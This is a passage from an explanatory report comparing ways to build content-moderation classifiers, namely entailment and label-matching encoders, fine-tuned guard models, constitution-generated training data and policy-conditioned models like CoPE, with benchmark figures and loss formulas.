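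The comparison with prompted models is less flattering. The benchmark's topic group has eleven datasets, and six of them are about toxic, offensive or sexual content, which makes it the closest part to moderation:

| Model | Macro F1, all 22 datasets | Macro F1, topic group |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large, general pre-training only | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, after entailment training | 0.60 | 0.50 |
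| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, prompted | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The model with the best overall score is a *reranker*, a model trained to score how relevant a document is to a search query. Aarab used the text as the query and the label descriptions as the documents. Training on relevance, another related task, carries over to classification, but in the topic group the reranker barely beat the prompted Qwen model of the same size and lost to Mistral Nemo. Aarab left out general models above 12 billion parameters, so the best current ones might beat the reranker by more. The labels were also short descriptions, without the definitions and exceptions of a real policy.

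### Meta's Few-Shot Learner

Meta added a version of entailment to its moderation system in 2021. Meta's *Harmful content can evolve quickly* (2021) describes the Few-Shot Learner, a model for text and images in more than 100 languages that was trained in three stages. The first stage used billions of general language examples, the second used violating and borderline content that Meta had labelled over the years, and the third used condensed text explaining a new policy.

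In Meta's example, a post declares love for an ethnic group and then wishes its members dead. The system adds the sentence "This is hate speech" to the post, and the correct answer is that this sentence follows from the post. An operator could give the model only a description of the policy, add fewer than 50 examples, or fine-tune it on a small labelled set. Even the first option differs from zero-shot prompting of a general model, because the model had already been trained on years of Meta's moderation decisions in the second stage.

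Meta wrote that the system could adapt to new kinds of harmful content within weeks instead of months. It also reported that harmful content became less prevalent on Facebook and Instagram in its tests, but didn't say by how much. The only comparison it quantified was with other few-shot methods, which its entailment method outperformed by 12% on average and by up to 55%. Meta didn't publish precision or recall, or test the model with each stage removed in turn, so readers can't tell how much the policy text contributed. Meta acknowledged that AI was a long way from reading dozens of pages of policy and enforcing them immediately.

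### Encoders that match content to labels

An entailment encoder has to read the post again for every label. Stepanov, Shtopko and colleagues (2025), in *GLiClass*, avoid this by putting the post and all the labels into a single input, with a marker before each label. The encoder processes them together, so its representation of the post depends on the labels and vice versa. It then scores each label k. In the simplest version the score is

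s_k = (t · c_k) / τ

where t is the list of numbers for the post, c_k is the list for the label, and τ is a constant that scales the scores. When the number of labels rose from 1 to 128, one entailment encoder slowed from 24.6 texts per second to 0.5, while the largest GLiClass model slowed only from 19.1 to 17.6.

GLiClass perhaps comes closest to being a model pre-trained for classification. Stepanov and colleagues first trained it on 1.2 million examples of text classification, sentiment analysis and entailment, a stage they call pre-training. But they started from encoders such as DeBERTa that had already gone through general pre-training.

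The largest GLiClass model averaged an F1 of 0.719, and the best entailment encoder averaged 0.682. The two averages cover slightly different datasets, but GLiClass is also ahead on the thirteen they appear to share, none of which tests a moderation policy. Nearly all of its lead on those thirteen comes from three datasets, which cover financial sentiment, spam and requests to a voice assistant.

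Labelled examples still help a great deal. With eight per label, the GLiClass models gained between 0.11 and 0.21 F1 on average. The largest model gained only 0.04 on film reviews, which are labelled positive or negative, but 0.30 on banking queries with 77 labels, many of them hard to tell apart by their short names. Overlapping moderation categories, such as rudeness and intolerance, may also be hard to tell apart by name.

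Newer encoders apply the design to AI safety, but their developers also train them on safety labels. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 0.3 billion parameters, trained on labelled prompts and replies from the WildGuard safety dataset. It averaged an F1 of 87.7 on prompts and 82.7 on replies, compared with 89.4 and 84.1 for the best of six much larger guard models. It was weak on replies in XSTest, whose harmless requests resemble harmful ones, scoring 74.3 compared with 94.7 for the best guard model. Operators can choose which of its built-in tasks to run, but the paper leaves tests on other moderation taxonomies to future work.

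In *Opir*, Stepanov and Smechov (2026) went further, training on a taxonomy of 996 labels, including labels for harmless content that could be mistaken for a violation. According to Knowledgator's *Opir-edge*, a documentation page from the company behind GLiClass, the largest Opir model averaged 0.805 on twelve safety tests, against 0.806 for the best guard model. On the same tests, GLiGuard averaged 0.691 and WildGuard 0.765, although the two had been almost level on prompts in GLiGuard's own evaluation. The scores evidently depend a lot on the choice of tests, and both developers chose tests on which their own model did well.

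These comparisons all use trained guard models. Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison between a label-matching encoder and a leading general model that has the full policy in its prompt. A long policy wouldn't fit into these encoders as they stand. GLiClass and Opir-edge were trained on inputs of at most 1,024 tokens, which is too short even for Bluesky's policy of about 3,000 words. An operator would have to compress the policy into short labels, and would probably lose many of its exceptions.

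## Fine-tuning on labels made under one fixed policy

A label-only classifier learns from annotators' labels and never receives the policy, so a long policy is not a problem. Later designs put short definitions in the prompt or use written rules to generate the training data, but they also train the model on one set of rules.

### Learning the rules from labels

Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one labelled post is

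loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is the annotators' label (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise) and p is the probability of a violation according to the model. If the post is a violation, a p of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a p of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, so confident mistakes count the most. After each small batch of posts, the training program calculates how every weight affects the loss and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it.

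The formula does not include the policy. Suppose the invented neighbourhood forum trains a classifier for its medicine rule, and the annotators have flagged offers of antibiotics and allowed offers of ibuprofen. The model might learn something close to the real rule, that over-the-counter medicine is allowed, or it might learn only the names of the drugs. Both give the same loss on the training posts. They differ only when a member offers a drug that none of those posts mentioned.

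Markov and colleagues ran into this problem with OpenAI's 2022 moderation model. The phrase "all immigrants" appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of them hateful, and the model could then score the phrase alone as hate. It also gave high hate scores to text containing a "#", probably because many of the hateful examples were short tweets. To correct such errors, the team wrote templates that apply the same insult to a group of people in one sentence and to an object, such as a blanket, in another, so that neither the insult nor the group's name was enough to predict the label.

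The model is a small GPT with eight small networks in place of its last layer, and each network outputs a separate probability for one category. The categories are sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, plus the most severe forms of the first three.

The team put much of its work into the labels. The annotators' instructions also defined content that comes close to a violation but is allowed, such as sex education or a hateful remark quoted in order to comment on it. To check the annotators, auditors relabelled twenty texts for each category, ten that the annotators had flagged and ten that the model had scored above 50%. Agreement on a random sample would be as uninformative as plain accuracy, for the same reason. The team also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other. Where a model's score conflicted with a label, the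 team treated the label as suspect. If more than 30% of a sample of suspect labels were wrong, annotators redid all of them.

The rarity of violations was a bigger problem. In a random batch of 2,000 texts from OpenAI's traffic, only three or four would be hateful. The team therefore used *active learning*, in which the current model helps choose what people label next. The model scored 500,000 texts, and annotators received a mix of random texts, high-scoring texts and texts with scores near 0.5. About 3% of the texts chosen this way were hateful, or roughly 60 in a batch of 2,000.

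Labels from OpenAI's own traffic turned out to matter far more than labels from elsewhere. The team trained the model on three datasets and tested each version on real traffic. The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, a measure much like average precision:

| Training data | Hate | Self-harm | Harassment | Sexual content | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.063 | 0.258 | 0.698 | 0.490 |
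| The same plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.086 | 0.326 | 0.726 | 0.532 |
| The same plus 60,000 examples from OpenAI's traffic | 0.843 | 0.621 | 0.453 | 0.943 | 0.640 |

The public examples differed from the traffic in length and style, and many came from datasets with other definitions of harm. Definitions also affected the comparison with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. OpenAI's model scored higher on test data labelled under OpenAI's taxonomy (0.797 against 0.691 for hate), while Perspective scored higher on comments labelled for toxicity, a category OpenAI's taxonomy lacks (0.977 against 0.930). Each classifier outperformed the other on labels like those it had learned from, so a platform that adopts another company's classifier also adopts much of that company's policy.

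### Putting the taxonomy in the prompt

Fixed-taxonomy models receive at least a summary of the rules. The prompt contains the content and one or more category definitions, and the verdict comes from the probability of a single output token. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes this setup in two guard models.

ShieldGemma's prompt includes the definition of one type of harm, and the model's answer is "Yes" for a violation or "No". Before a language model produces a token, it gives every possible token a raw score, and the formula from the entailment example turns the scores of these two into a probability. If "Yes" gets 2.0 and "No" gets 0.5, the probability of a violation is

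e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.82

The operator can apply any threshold to this number, and the model doesn't have to write anything out. To check for several types of harm, the operator runs the model once for each.

Llama Guard 3 checks content against all 14 of its categories in one pass. The categories come from a taxonomy by the industry group MLCommons. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the category. The probability that the first token is "unsafe" can serve as a score.

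Training uses the same kind of loss as before, with the correct token in place of the label y. A new category is easier to try with ShieldGemma, because an operator can write its definition into the prompt and get a score immediately, while OpenAI's 2022 model would need a ninth output network and labels to train it. But ShieldGemma's score may be unreliable. Its training repeated the same few definitions, so the model could reach a low loss by memorising what each category covers while making little use of the definition in the prompt. This may be one reason guard models did poorly on Bluesky's posts.

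The definitions are also much shorter than a platform's policy. ShieldGemma's hate speech definition prohibits content that targets people for protected attributes, specifically mentions racial slurs, and allows positive references to a protected group. Llama Guard 3 defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people because of characteristics such as race. The model has to learn from its training examples how to classify cases that these definitions leave open.

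### Generating training data from written rules

Developers can also start from the rules and have a language model write the examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic built this way to screen conversations with its model Claude for help with chemical and other weapons. The written rules, called a *constitution*, list categories of harmful and harmless content. For chemical weapons, the constitution lists acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless.

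The training has four steps:

1. A language model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests writes questions covering every category, then writes harmful and harmless replies to them.
2. Another model removes any examples in which the first one refused after all.
3. The researchers multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and changing their style.
4. They fine-tune one language model to classify users' messages and another to classify replies. They also add a pool of harmless messages written by contractors, to reduce false alarms.

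The reply classifier has to work while Claude is still writing, so it produces a new score after every token. Its loss for a reply of T tokens is

loss = λ × L_text + Σ L_CE(y, p_t), summed over t = 1 to T

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss from above, y is the label of the whole reply, and p_t is the probability, after the first t tokens, that the whole reply is harmful. L_text is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, and the constant λ sets its weight. Because every position has the label of the finished reply, the model learns to predict early whether a reply will be harmful. The researchers got better results when they defined p_t as the highest score up to that point. This matches real use, where the system stops a reply as soon as one score passes the threshold and can't reverse the decision.

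Sharma and colleagues found that listing the harmless categories was essential for avoiding false alarms. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model with downloadable weights. Each part of its constitution also names legitimate contexts, such as journalism, legal discussion and support for victims. The developers use these contexts to generate harmless examples that share the topic and vocabulary of harmful ones but differ in intent.

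The first prototype of Anthropic's classifiers refused too many harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's summary of the work, reports a test of the improved version on 5,000 conversations from real traffic. Claude's refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers than without them, which is equivalent to 19 conversations and was not statistically significant.

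Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the successor wrongly refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of use, which the company describes as a drop of 87%. The comparison is loose, because the two figures come from different periods and the earlier one was hard to tell apart from zero. Part of the improvement may also come from the system's design rather than better training data. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a first stage that uses little compute, screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger second stage. A false alarm in the first stage blocks an exchange only if the second stage also flags it. For example, if the first stage wrongly flagged 5% of harmless exchanges and the second confirmed 1% of those, the system would block 0.05% of harmless exchanges.

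This method removes most of the human labelling, but the generated examples reflect how the generating model interprets the rules, including any mistakes. Markov's team had tried something similar with GPT-3, generating twice as many examples as they had human labels and labelling each one by what the prompt had asked for. Adding them made the classifier worse. The models Anthropic used were far better than GPT-3, and the weapons rules may also be easier to illustrate than the line between rudeness and harassment. Sharma's team tested prompted classifiers at first but haven't published a comparison of accuracy, so their work doesn't show how much more accurate training made the classifier than prompting a model with the constitution.

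### Trained classifiers against prompted models

The best-known comparison is by Bucher and Martini (2024), in *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*. They fine-tuned five small encoders and prompted GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on four tasks from political science. None of the tasks involves a policy violation. The fine-tuned models won all four, and three of them by a huge margin:

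| Task | Labels for training | Macro F1, best fine-tuned model | Macro F1, best prompted general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of news about the US economy | About 1,200 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Tweets for or against Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court | About 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Anger in German political texts | About 7,800 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Parties' opposition to the EU | About 3,100 | 0.82 | 0.26 |

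Those three margins probably reflect the wording of these particular prompts more than the limits of prompting in general. The published prompt for the Kavanaugh tweets never mentions Kavanaugh. With that prompt, the model has to identify the "attitudinal stance towards the given text", which is a different task. In the EU task, 83% of the texts belong to a middle category for parties that criticise EU policies or demand reform, but the category's name in the prompt is "Pro-Leave demands".

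On the anger task, which had two labels, the general models were right only 15 to 20% of the time. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the labels were very likely swapped somewhere. Reversing the answers would give accuracies of 80 to 85%, close to the fine-tuned models' 87 to 89%. The remaining evidence is the news task, where the label names were clear and fine-tuning had a six-point advantage.

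Trained models still usually outperform prompted ones in newer comparisons that use better prompts. For *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) ran Jev, the model mentioned earlier that returns a choice and a probability instead of text, on 46 test sets from 23 published papers. The prompts quoted the papers' own label definitions. Jev matched or beat the original paper's method on 12 test sets. These were four of the 38 where the original method had learned from the paper's own labelled data, and all eight of the others. On HateXplain, a three-class hate speech test set, Jev's macro F1 was 0.556, against 0.640 for the trained model.

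Shortfalls occurred most often because annotators had followed a convention that isn't clear from the label's name. In one hate speech dataset, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups or the supremacy of the author's own group. They gave this label to 150 test posts, while Jev applied it literally and gave it to 85.

Missing conventions would also explain two other results. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned model on sentiment, but most did worse on genre and topic, where the labels follow specific guidelines. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), fine-tuning a GPT model on German survey answers raised its macro F1 to 0.87, which was 16 points above prompting it with a few examples. Much of the gain came from categories for answers without real content, whose names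 make it hard to guess what belongs in them.

Writing the missing conventions into the prompt solves only part of the problem. Šuppa and Kopčan tried this with 65 sentences that state a convention, and scores rose by an average of 2.5 points, while a full rewrite of the questions with the help of labelled data added 14.4 points. Some of what a model learns from labels is evidently hard to put into a sentence, or at least nobody has found the right one yet.

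### How many labels it takes

Bucher and Martini also trained one of their encoders, RoBERTa Large, on 50 to 1,000 labels. With more than 200 labels, it beat an entailment model that had no task-specific training on all four tasks. The improvement levelled off after about 500.

The number of labels needed varies a lot between tasks. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) measured how many labels the encoder DeBERTa-v3-large needed to overtake Jev. It needed 100 to 250 on HateXplain and 2,500 to 5,000 on HWU64, a set of requests sorted into 64 intentions. On CLINC150, which has 150 intentions, it didn't clearly overtake Jev even with the full training set.

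Part of the difference is due to the number of categories. HateXplain has three, so 100 to 250 labels is 33 to 83 per category, close to the 39 to 78 for HWU64. But this can't explain CLINC150, where the intent names may already contain nearly all the information Jev needs.

Prompted models can benefit from labels too. Šuppa and Kopčan gave several methods the same 500 training labels and measured how much of the gap between zero-shot Jev and each paper's own method they closed:

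| Use of the 500 labels | Median share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a small encoder | 59% |
| Rewriting Jev's questions and adjusting its probabilities | 72% |
| Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, a large general model | 97% |

Fine-tuning was still the best use of the labels, but only with a large model. A platform with a few hundred labels would have done better to improve its prompts than to fine-tune a small encoder.

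Training can work much better than prompting when there are tens of thousands of labels. In *SHELF* (2026), an encoder trained on 37,795 documents sorted them into 21 library subjects with a macro F1 of 0.889, while the best prompted model, though much larger, scored 0.586. Library subjects involve many cataloguing conventions, so this is close to the best case for training.

Thumbtack, an American marketplace for home services, made the same comparison on real policy violations. It screens messages between customers and professionals for abuse, requests for employment and similar violations. According to ZenML's *Fine-tuned LLM for Message Content Moderation and Trust & Safety* (2024), a third-party summary, the company first prompted two general models to classify 1,000 messages, 100 of them suspicious. The best prompt reached an AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Fine-tuning on a few thousand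 labelled messages improved the results considerably, and fine-tuning on tens of thousands raised the AUC to 0.93.

The sample had only 100 suspicious messages, so the figure of 0.56 could easily be off by 0.06, but that makes little difference to a gap this wide. It matters more that the summary doesn't name the models or reproduce the prompts. A result so close to chance suggests that the prompts left out much of what Thumbtack's reviewers knew, and the trial took place in 2024 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about a current model with a full policy. Raghavan and Demsyn-Jones report in the company's own account, *Thumbtack Powering Safe, Smart Home Services on Databricks with GenAI*, that the fine-tuned model increased precision 3.7 times and recall 1.5 times compared with an older, smaller classifier. They don't mention the prompting trial.

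The car-shopping company Edmunds had the opposite experience. ZenML reports that Edmunds tried fine-tuning first and was disappointed because its moderation rules were too complex, and that prompting then looked more promising. The summary gives no figures, including the number of labels. OpenAI's experience is closer to Thumbtack's. It has said that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its own policy-reading model.

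### A few hundred expert labels

Tens of thousands of labels are expensive, especially if experts have to make them. Google's advertising team found that a few hundred can be enough if they are the right ones. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a process that begins with a prompted model:

1. The model receives a description of the forbidden content, such as clickbait, and labels a large number of ads.
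2. The system groups similar ads together, separately for those the model flagged and those it passed.
3. Where a flagged group overlaps with a passed one, the system picks out pairs of ads that are nearly alike but have different labels.
4. Experts label these pairs. Half of the purpose is training and half is testing, so the team splits the labels randomly between the two.
5. The team fine-tunes the model on its share, and the process starts again. It ends when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

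The team compared this with fine-tuning on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. It used two small Gemini models and two tasks, one harder than the other, and measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa:

| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Agreement between crowd workers and experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
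| 1.8-billion-parameter model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved by 55 to 65% with 250 to 450 expert labels. The smaller model matched its earlier performance with a tiny fraction of the data. These experiments cut the number of labels by a factor of 200 to 400. The factor of 10,000 in the title refers to larger models in production, for which Google gives no scores.

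The expert labels were more accurate, the ads were more informative, and about 40% of the ads were violations, compared with 5% in the crowd data, so it's hard to say which difference caused the improvement. Krause and Chang write that labels need a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably, which suggests that accuracy matters a lot. The test also favoured the new method, since the test ads came from the same selection of borderline pairs as the expert training ads. The gap between the expert-trained and crowd-trained models might have been smaller on ordinary ads.

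Even the best model remained far below the experts. Google doesn't report how the prompted model scored before fine-tuning, so the experiment shows how to train with fewer labels but not whether training was better than prompting.

### Equally accurate classifiers that disagree

Trained classifiers also show predictive multiplicity, the disagreement between equally accurate systems that Spotify's researchers found when they reworded a policy. Gomez and colleagues demonstrated this for toxicity detection in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024). Training starts from partly random weights, and a different random start can produce a model that is just as accurate overall but classifies particular texts the opposite way.

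Bucher and Martini trained every encoder three times with different random starts. The accuracy of most encoders barely changed between runs, but here too, accuracy figures don't show how often the three versions gave the same text different labels.

Disagreements between prompts are easier to investigate than disagreements between fine-tuned models, because an operator can compare the prompts and see what changed. Two training runs may differ only in their random seed, which doesn't explain to a user why one model would remove a post and the other would keep it. Operators can partly address this by training several models and sending posts they disagree on to human reviewers.

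### Misjudged context

A short taxonomy can also go wrong when a word's meaning depends on who uses it. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur against them and use it with pride or affection. Chance and Chang tested how moderation systems handle this, using 300 English posts that contain a racial, anti-gay or misogynistic slur. At least five annotators from the affected community labelled each post, and about 59% of the uses were reclaimed.

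The guard model WildGuard flagged every post that used a reclaimed slur as harmful. Llama Guard 3 also flagged many reclaimed uses of the racial and anti-gay slurs, nearly always as hate, although its definition of hate requires content that demeans or dehumanises. A friendly greeting between members of the same group does neither. Llama Guard 3 seems to have reacted to the slur rather than applied the definition.

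General models were not reliably better than fine-tuned ones. Llama 3 and Llama Guard 3 performed almost equally, and ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the general model it is built on. Kappa with the annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all systems. For the racial slur, kappa was negative for nearly every system. Most systems were less accurate than a program that always answers "reclaimed".

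The test was harsher than it looks, however. Annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group in question, but the basic prompt for the general models left this out, and the guard models weren't given it either. Without that assumption, many of the posts are ambiguous. WildGuard was also designed to screen requests to AI systems, not social media posts. The general models in the test, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now old.

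Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompts. F1 improved for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3. For ShieldGemma, they added a sentence to the hate speech definition saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, and its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory posts, which the exception didn't cover.

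The audit concludes that Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard can't be corrected through the prompt at all. But it ran Llama Guard 3 only with the standard categories, so this remains untested for that model. The categories are part of Llama Guard 3's prompt, and Inan's team had some success with new ones in the first version of Llama Guard.

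## Fine-tuning a model to apply whatever policy it is given

A model trained on the same few definitions throughout can learn to label posts well while ignoring the definitions. Developers of policy-conditioned models prevent this by varying the policy between examples. They include the same post several times, with policies that give the post opposite labels.

### One post under three policies

Take the invented neighbourhood forum again, and the member who is giving away an unopened box of prescription antibiotics. The training data could include that post three times:

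| Policy in the prompt | Correct label |
|---|---|
| Members may not sell, swap or give away medicine, except medicine that pharmacies sell without a prescription. | Violation |
| Members may not sell, swap or give away medicine, except that they may give away unopened medicine. | Allowed |
| Members may not sell or swap medicine, except medicine that pharmacies sell without a prescription. | Allowed |

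A label-only classifier receives the same input all three times, so it has to give the post the same probability of violation, p, each time. Its average loss is

loss = −(1/3) log p − (2/3) log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 1/3, where it is about 0.64. Further training can't reduce it. A model that also receives the policy can bring p close to 1 in the first case and close to 0 in the other two, and its loss then falls almost to zero. Training therefore pushes the model to use the policy's text.

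The model could still use the policy text superficially. It might learn only that the policy in the top row is strict and the others are lenient. A post offering the same box for £10 would expose this, because it violates all three policies. Or the model might estimate how strict a policy is overall and how bad a post looks, then compare the two. The policy in the bottom row makes that harder because it differs from the top one by only a few words, which change the label for gifts but not for sales.

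### How Zentropi trained CoPE

Chakrabarti and colleagues call this method *contradictory example training*. They used it for CoPE, a model from Zentropi, the company where Chakrabarti and Willner work. It covers seven areas: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity. For each area they wrote a seed policy of middling strictness, with a definition, a list of violations, a list of exceptions and some borderline examples. They then multiplied it in two stages:

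1. They wrote four more versions of the policy, ranging from very permissive to very strict. To loosen a policy, they removed prohibitions or added exceptions, and to tighten it they did the reverse. Each version also has its own phrasing.
2. In some of the areas, they made three to five small changes to each of the five policies, such as removing two groups from the list of protected groups. They left the rest of the wording alone, so that the model would have to notice the change.

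One seed policy yielded roughly 15 to 25 policies in this way, each with its own labels for the same posts. The policies didn't have to be sensible. A hate-speech policy that protects an odd selection of groups is as useful for training as a good one, and maybe more useful, because the model can't predict its contents.

The base model was Google's Gemma 2 9B, which has 9 billion parameters (another word for weights). The team didn't retrain all of them. It trained a *LoRA adapter* (short for low-rank adaptation), a small addition to a model whose original weights stay fixed. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses

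W + B × A

where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. Only B and A change in training. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights. With B at 4,000 by 16 and A at 16 by 4,000, the adapter has 128,000, or 0.8% as many. Their product has the same shape as W, so it can adjust every weight, but only in a limited number of patterns. This makes training much cheaper, and it leaves most of what the base model knows intact.

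In use, CoPE receives a policy and a text and produces one token, 1 or 0. It doesn't explain its verdict.

### Policies that readers apply alike

Contradictory examples only work if each policy is clear. Chakrabarti and colleagues give the example of a rule against offensive content about protected groups. Since the rule doesn't define "offensive", labellers would rely on their general sense of the word, and the model could match their labels by relying on its own. A rule that prohibits calls for violence, defines violence and lists the protected groups leaves less room for labellers or the model to do this.

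The team therefore wanted policies that independent readers would apply in the same way, and set a standard of 0.9 for their agreement, measured by F1. To get there, it used a procedure called *Binocular Labeling*:

1. Someone writes a policy, and a general model (Claude 3 Opus) rewrites it in different words with the same meaning. A person tidies up the result.
2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, labels the same posts under both wordings.
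3. People review only the posts on which the two sets of labels differ, and decide which label is the more faithful reading.
4. The team uses these cases, and SafetyKit's explanations, to clarify the policy. It then starts again with the new version, and stops when the two sets of labels agree with an F1 above 0.9.

To measure agreement with F1, the team treats one set of labels as the truth and scores the other against it. Suppose SafetyKit flags 100 of 1,000 posts under each wording, and 90 posts are flagged under both. Precision and recall are both 90%, so F1 is 0.9. The reviewers have to read only the 20 posts where the labels differ, instead of all 1,000.

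However, if both wordings lead SafetyKit to the same mistake, the labels match and nobody checks them. The paper describes the 0.9 standard as agreement between people, but the procedure measures how often one AI tool gives the same label under both wordings. The paper doesn't report how often two people applying the finished policies gave the same label.

The need for clarity also limits what such a model can learn. The team left out any rule that requires judging whether a claim is true or what the author intended. That excludes misinformation and would also exclude LinkedIn's spam policy, which begins with a question about intent. Chakrabarti and colleagues accept that highly subjective categories may never reach 0.9, but suggest that this may be useful because it forces a platform to spell out its criteria.

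### CoPE against GPT-4o

The paper reports these F1 scores:

| Test set | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Hate speech, outside dataset (Ethos) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Toxicity | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.49 | – |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Self-harm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Harassment | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

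A 9-billion-parameter model matched or beat GPT-4o, a far larger model, on every set. The gap was widest on harassment because GPT-4o flagged only 17% of the violations, though it raised no false alarms. A prompt that made GPT-4o flag content more readily might have closed much of the gap.

CoPE's lead on hate speech might also disappear on real traffic. CoPE had a precision of 89% and a recall of 93%, against 97% and 78% for GPT-4o. Both models judged the same posts, so these figures imply that CoPE wrongly flagged harmless posts about five times as often. If half the test posts were violations, and both models kept the same error rates on a platform where 1% are, GPT-4o's F1 would be 0.37 and CoPE's 0.14. (An operator could reduce the false alarms by raising the threshold on the probability of CoPE's one token.)

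A bigger concern is that most of the labels, in both training and testing, came from SafetyKit, so the scores partly measure agreement with SafetyKit. That might favour GPT-4o, which is closely related to the model SafetyKit uses, but it probably favours CoPE more, since CoPE was trained on SafetyKit's labels. On Ethos, which has labels from another source, CoPE only tied with GPT-4o. It was barely ahead of ShieldGemma and of Llama Guard 3, which scored 0.83, although both are fixed-taxonomy models. But Ethos isn't a strict test of policy-following, because a model with an ordinary idea of hate speech can do well on it.

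The test policies did not appear in training, but they were a random selection from the same families of variations, so a test policy might fall between two that the model had seen. This is a fair test of whether CoPE can handle a new version of a familiar policy, but it provides little evidence about how CoPE handles policies on other subjects.

The team did not test Gemma 2 9B without the adapter, so the gain from training is unknown. Llama 3.1 8B is similar in size and did much worse, but it is a different model. The team also did not train a second model without the contradictions, so their effect is unknown too. GPT-4o is now an old model to compare against, though it made more sense when CoPE was released. ROOST's documentation page, *Zentropi CoPE*, dates the release to July 2025.

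### CoPE-B

The second version came out in May 2026. It is a LoRA fine-tune of Gemma 4 26B, which has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion of them for each token. The policy and content together can run to 256,000 tokens, up from 8,000 for the first version, which was too short for Meta's full policy. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, the model's documentation page, includes the comparison with the base model that the paper lacked:

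| F1 | Gemma 4 26B (base model) | CoPE-B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Harassment | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Hate speech | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Sexual content | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Toxicity | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Violence | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Training added about five points on average, but it lowered the score in two of the seven areas. The trained model leads GPT-5.4 on average, but without the toxicity row, GPT-5.4 would be very slightly ahead.

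Toxicity is also the hardest result to interpret. Zentropi defines it narrowly, as incivility towards other people in the conversation. The base model caught every violation, but more than half of the posts it flagged did not violate the policy, as would be expected if it applied the everyday meaning of "toxic". CoPE-B raised precision from 0.48 to 0.76, while recall fell to 0.85. It may have followed the definition more closely, or it may have learned Zentropi's idea of toxicity from the same team's other toxicity policies, which were in its training data. Zentropi says that no test policy or post appeared in training, but the test covers the same seven areas as the training data, so the results fit either explanation.

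The test sets are also small. The published recall figures are consistent with about 30 violations for drugs, 33 for toxicity and 39 for violence, so a single violation changes recall by about three points. The gains of 15 points on toxicity and 12 on violence are probably real, but the one-point difference between CoPE-B and the original CoPE, which averaged 0.80 on the same tests, could easily be due to chance.

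Zentropi says CoPE-B's main improvement is steerability, the ability to change its verdict on the same content when the policy changes. It promised a separate benchmark for this, but published no results from it when it released the model. ROOST, an organisation that promotes open tools for online safety, wrote when CoPE-B came out that the field lacks reliable benchmarks for safety models, and that models which accept any policy are especially hard to assess. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B-MM* reports an average F1 of 0.82 on text for the version that handles images and video, but no public benchmark covers that version's verdicts on images.

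The policy's wording still matters with a trained model. Zentropi warns that a policy tuned for the first CoPE may not be the best one for CoPE-B. It suggests that users who get poor results on sexual content adjust their policy to fit a set of labelled examples.

### Relabelling under edited rules

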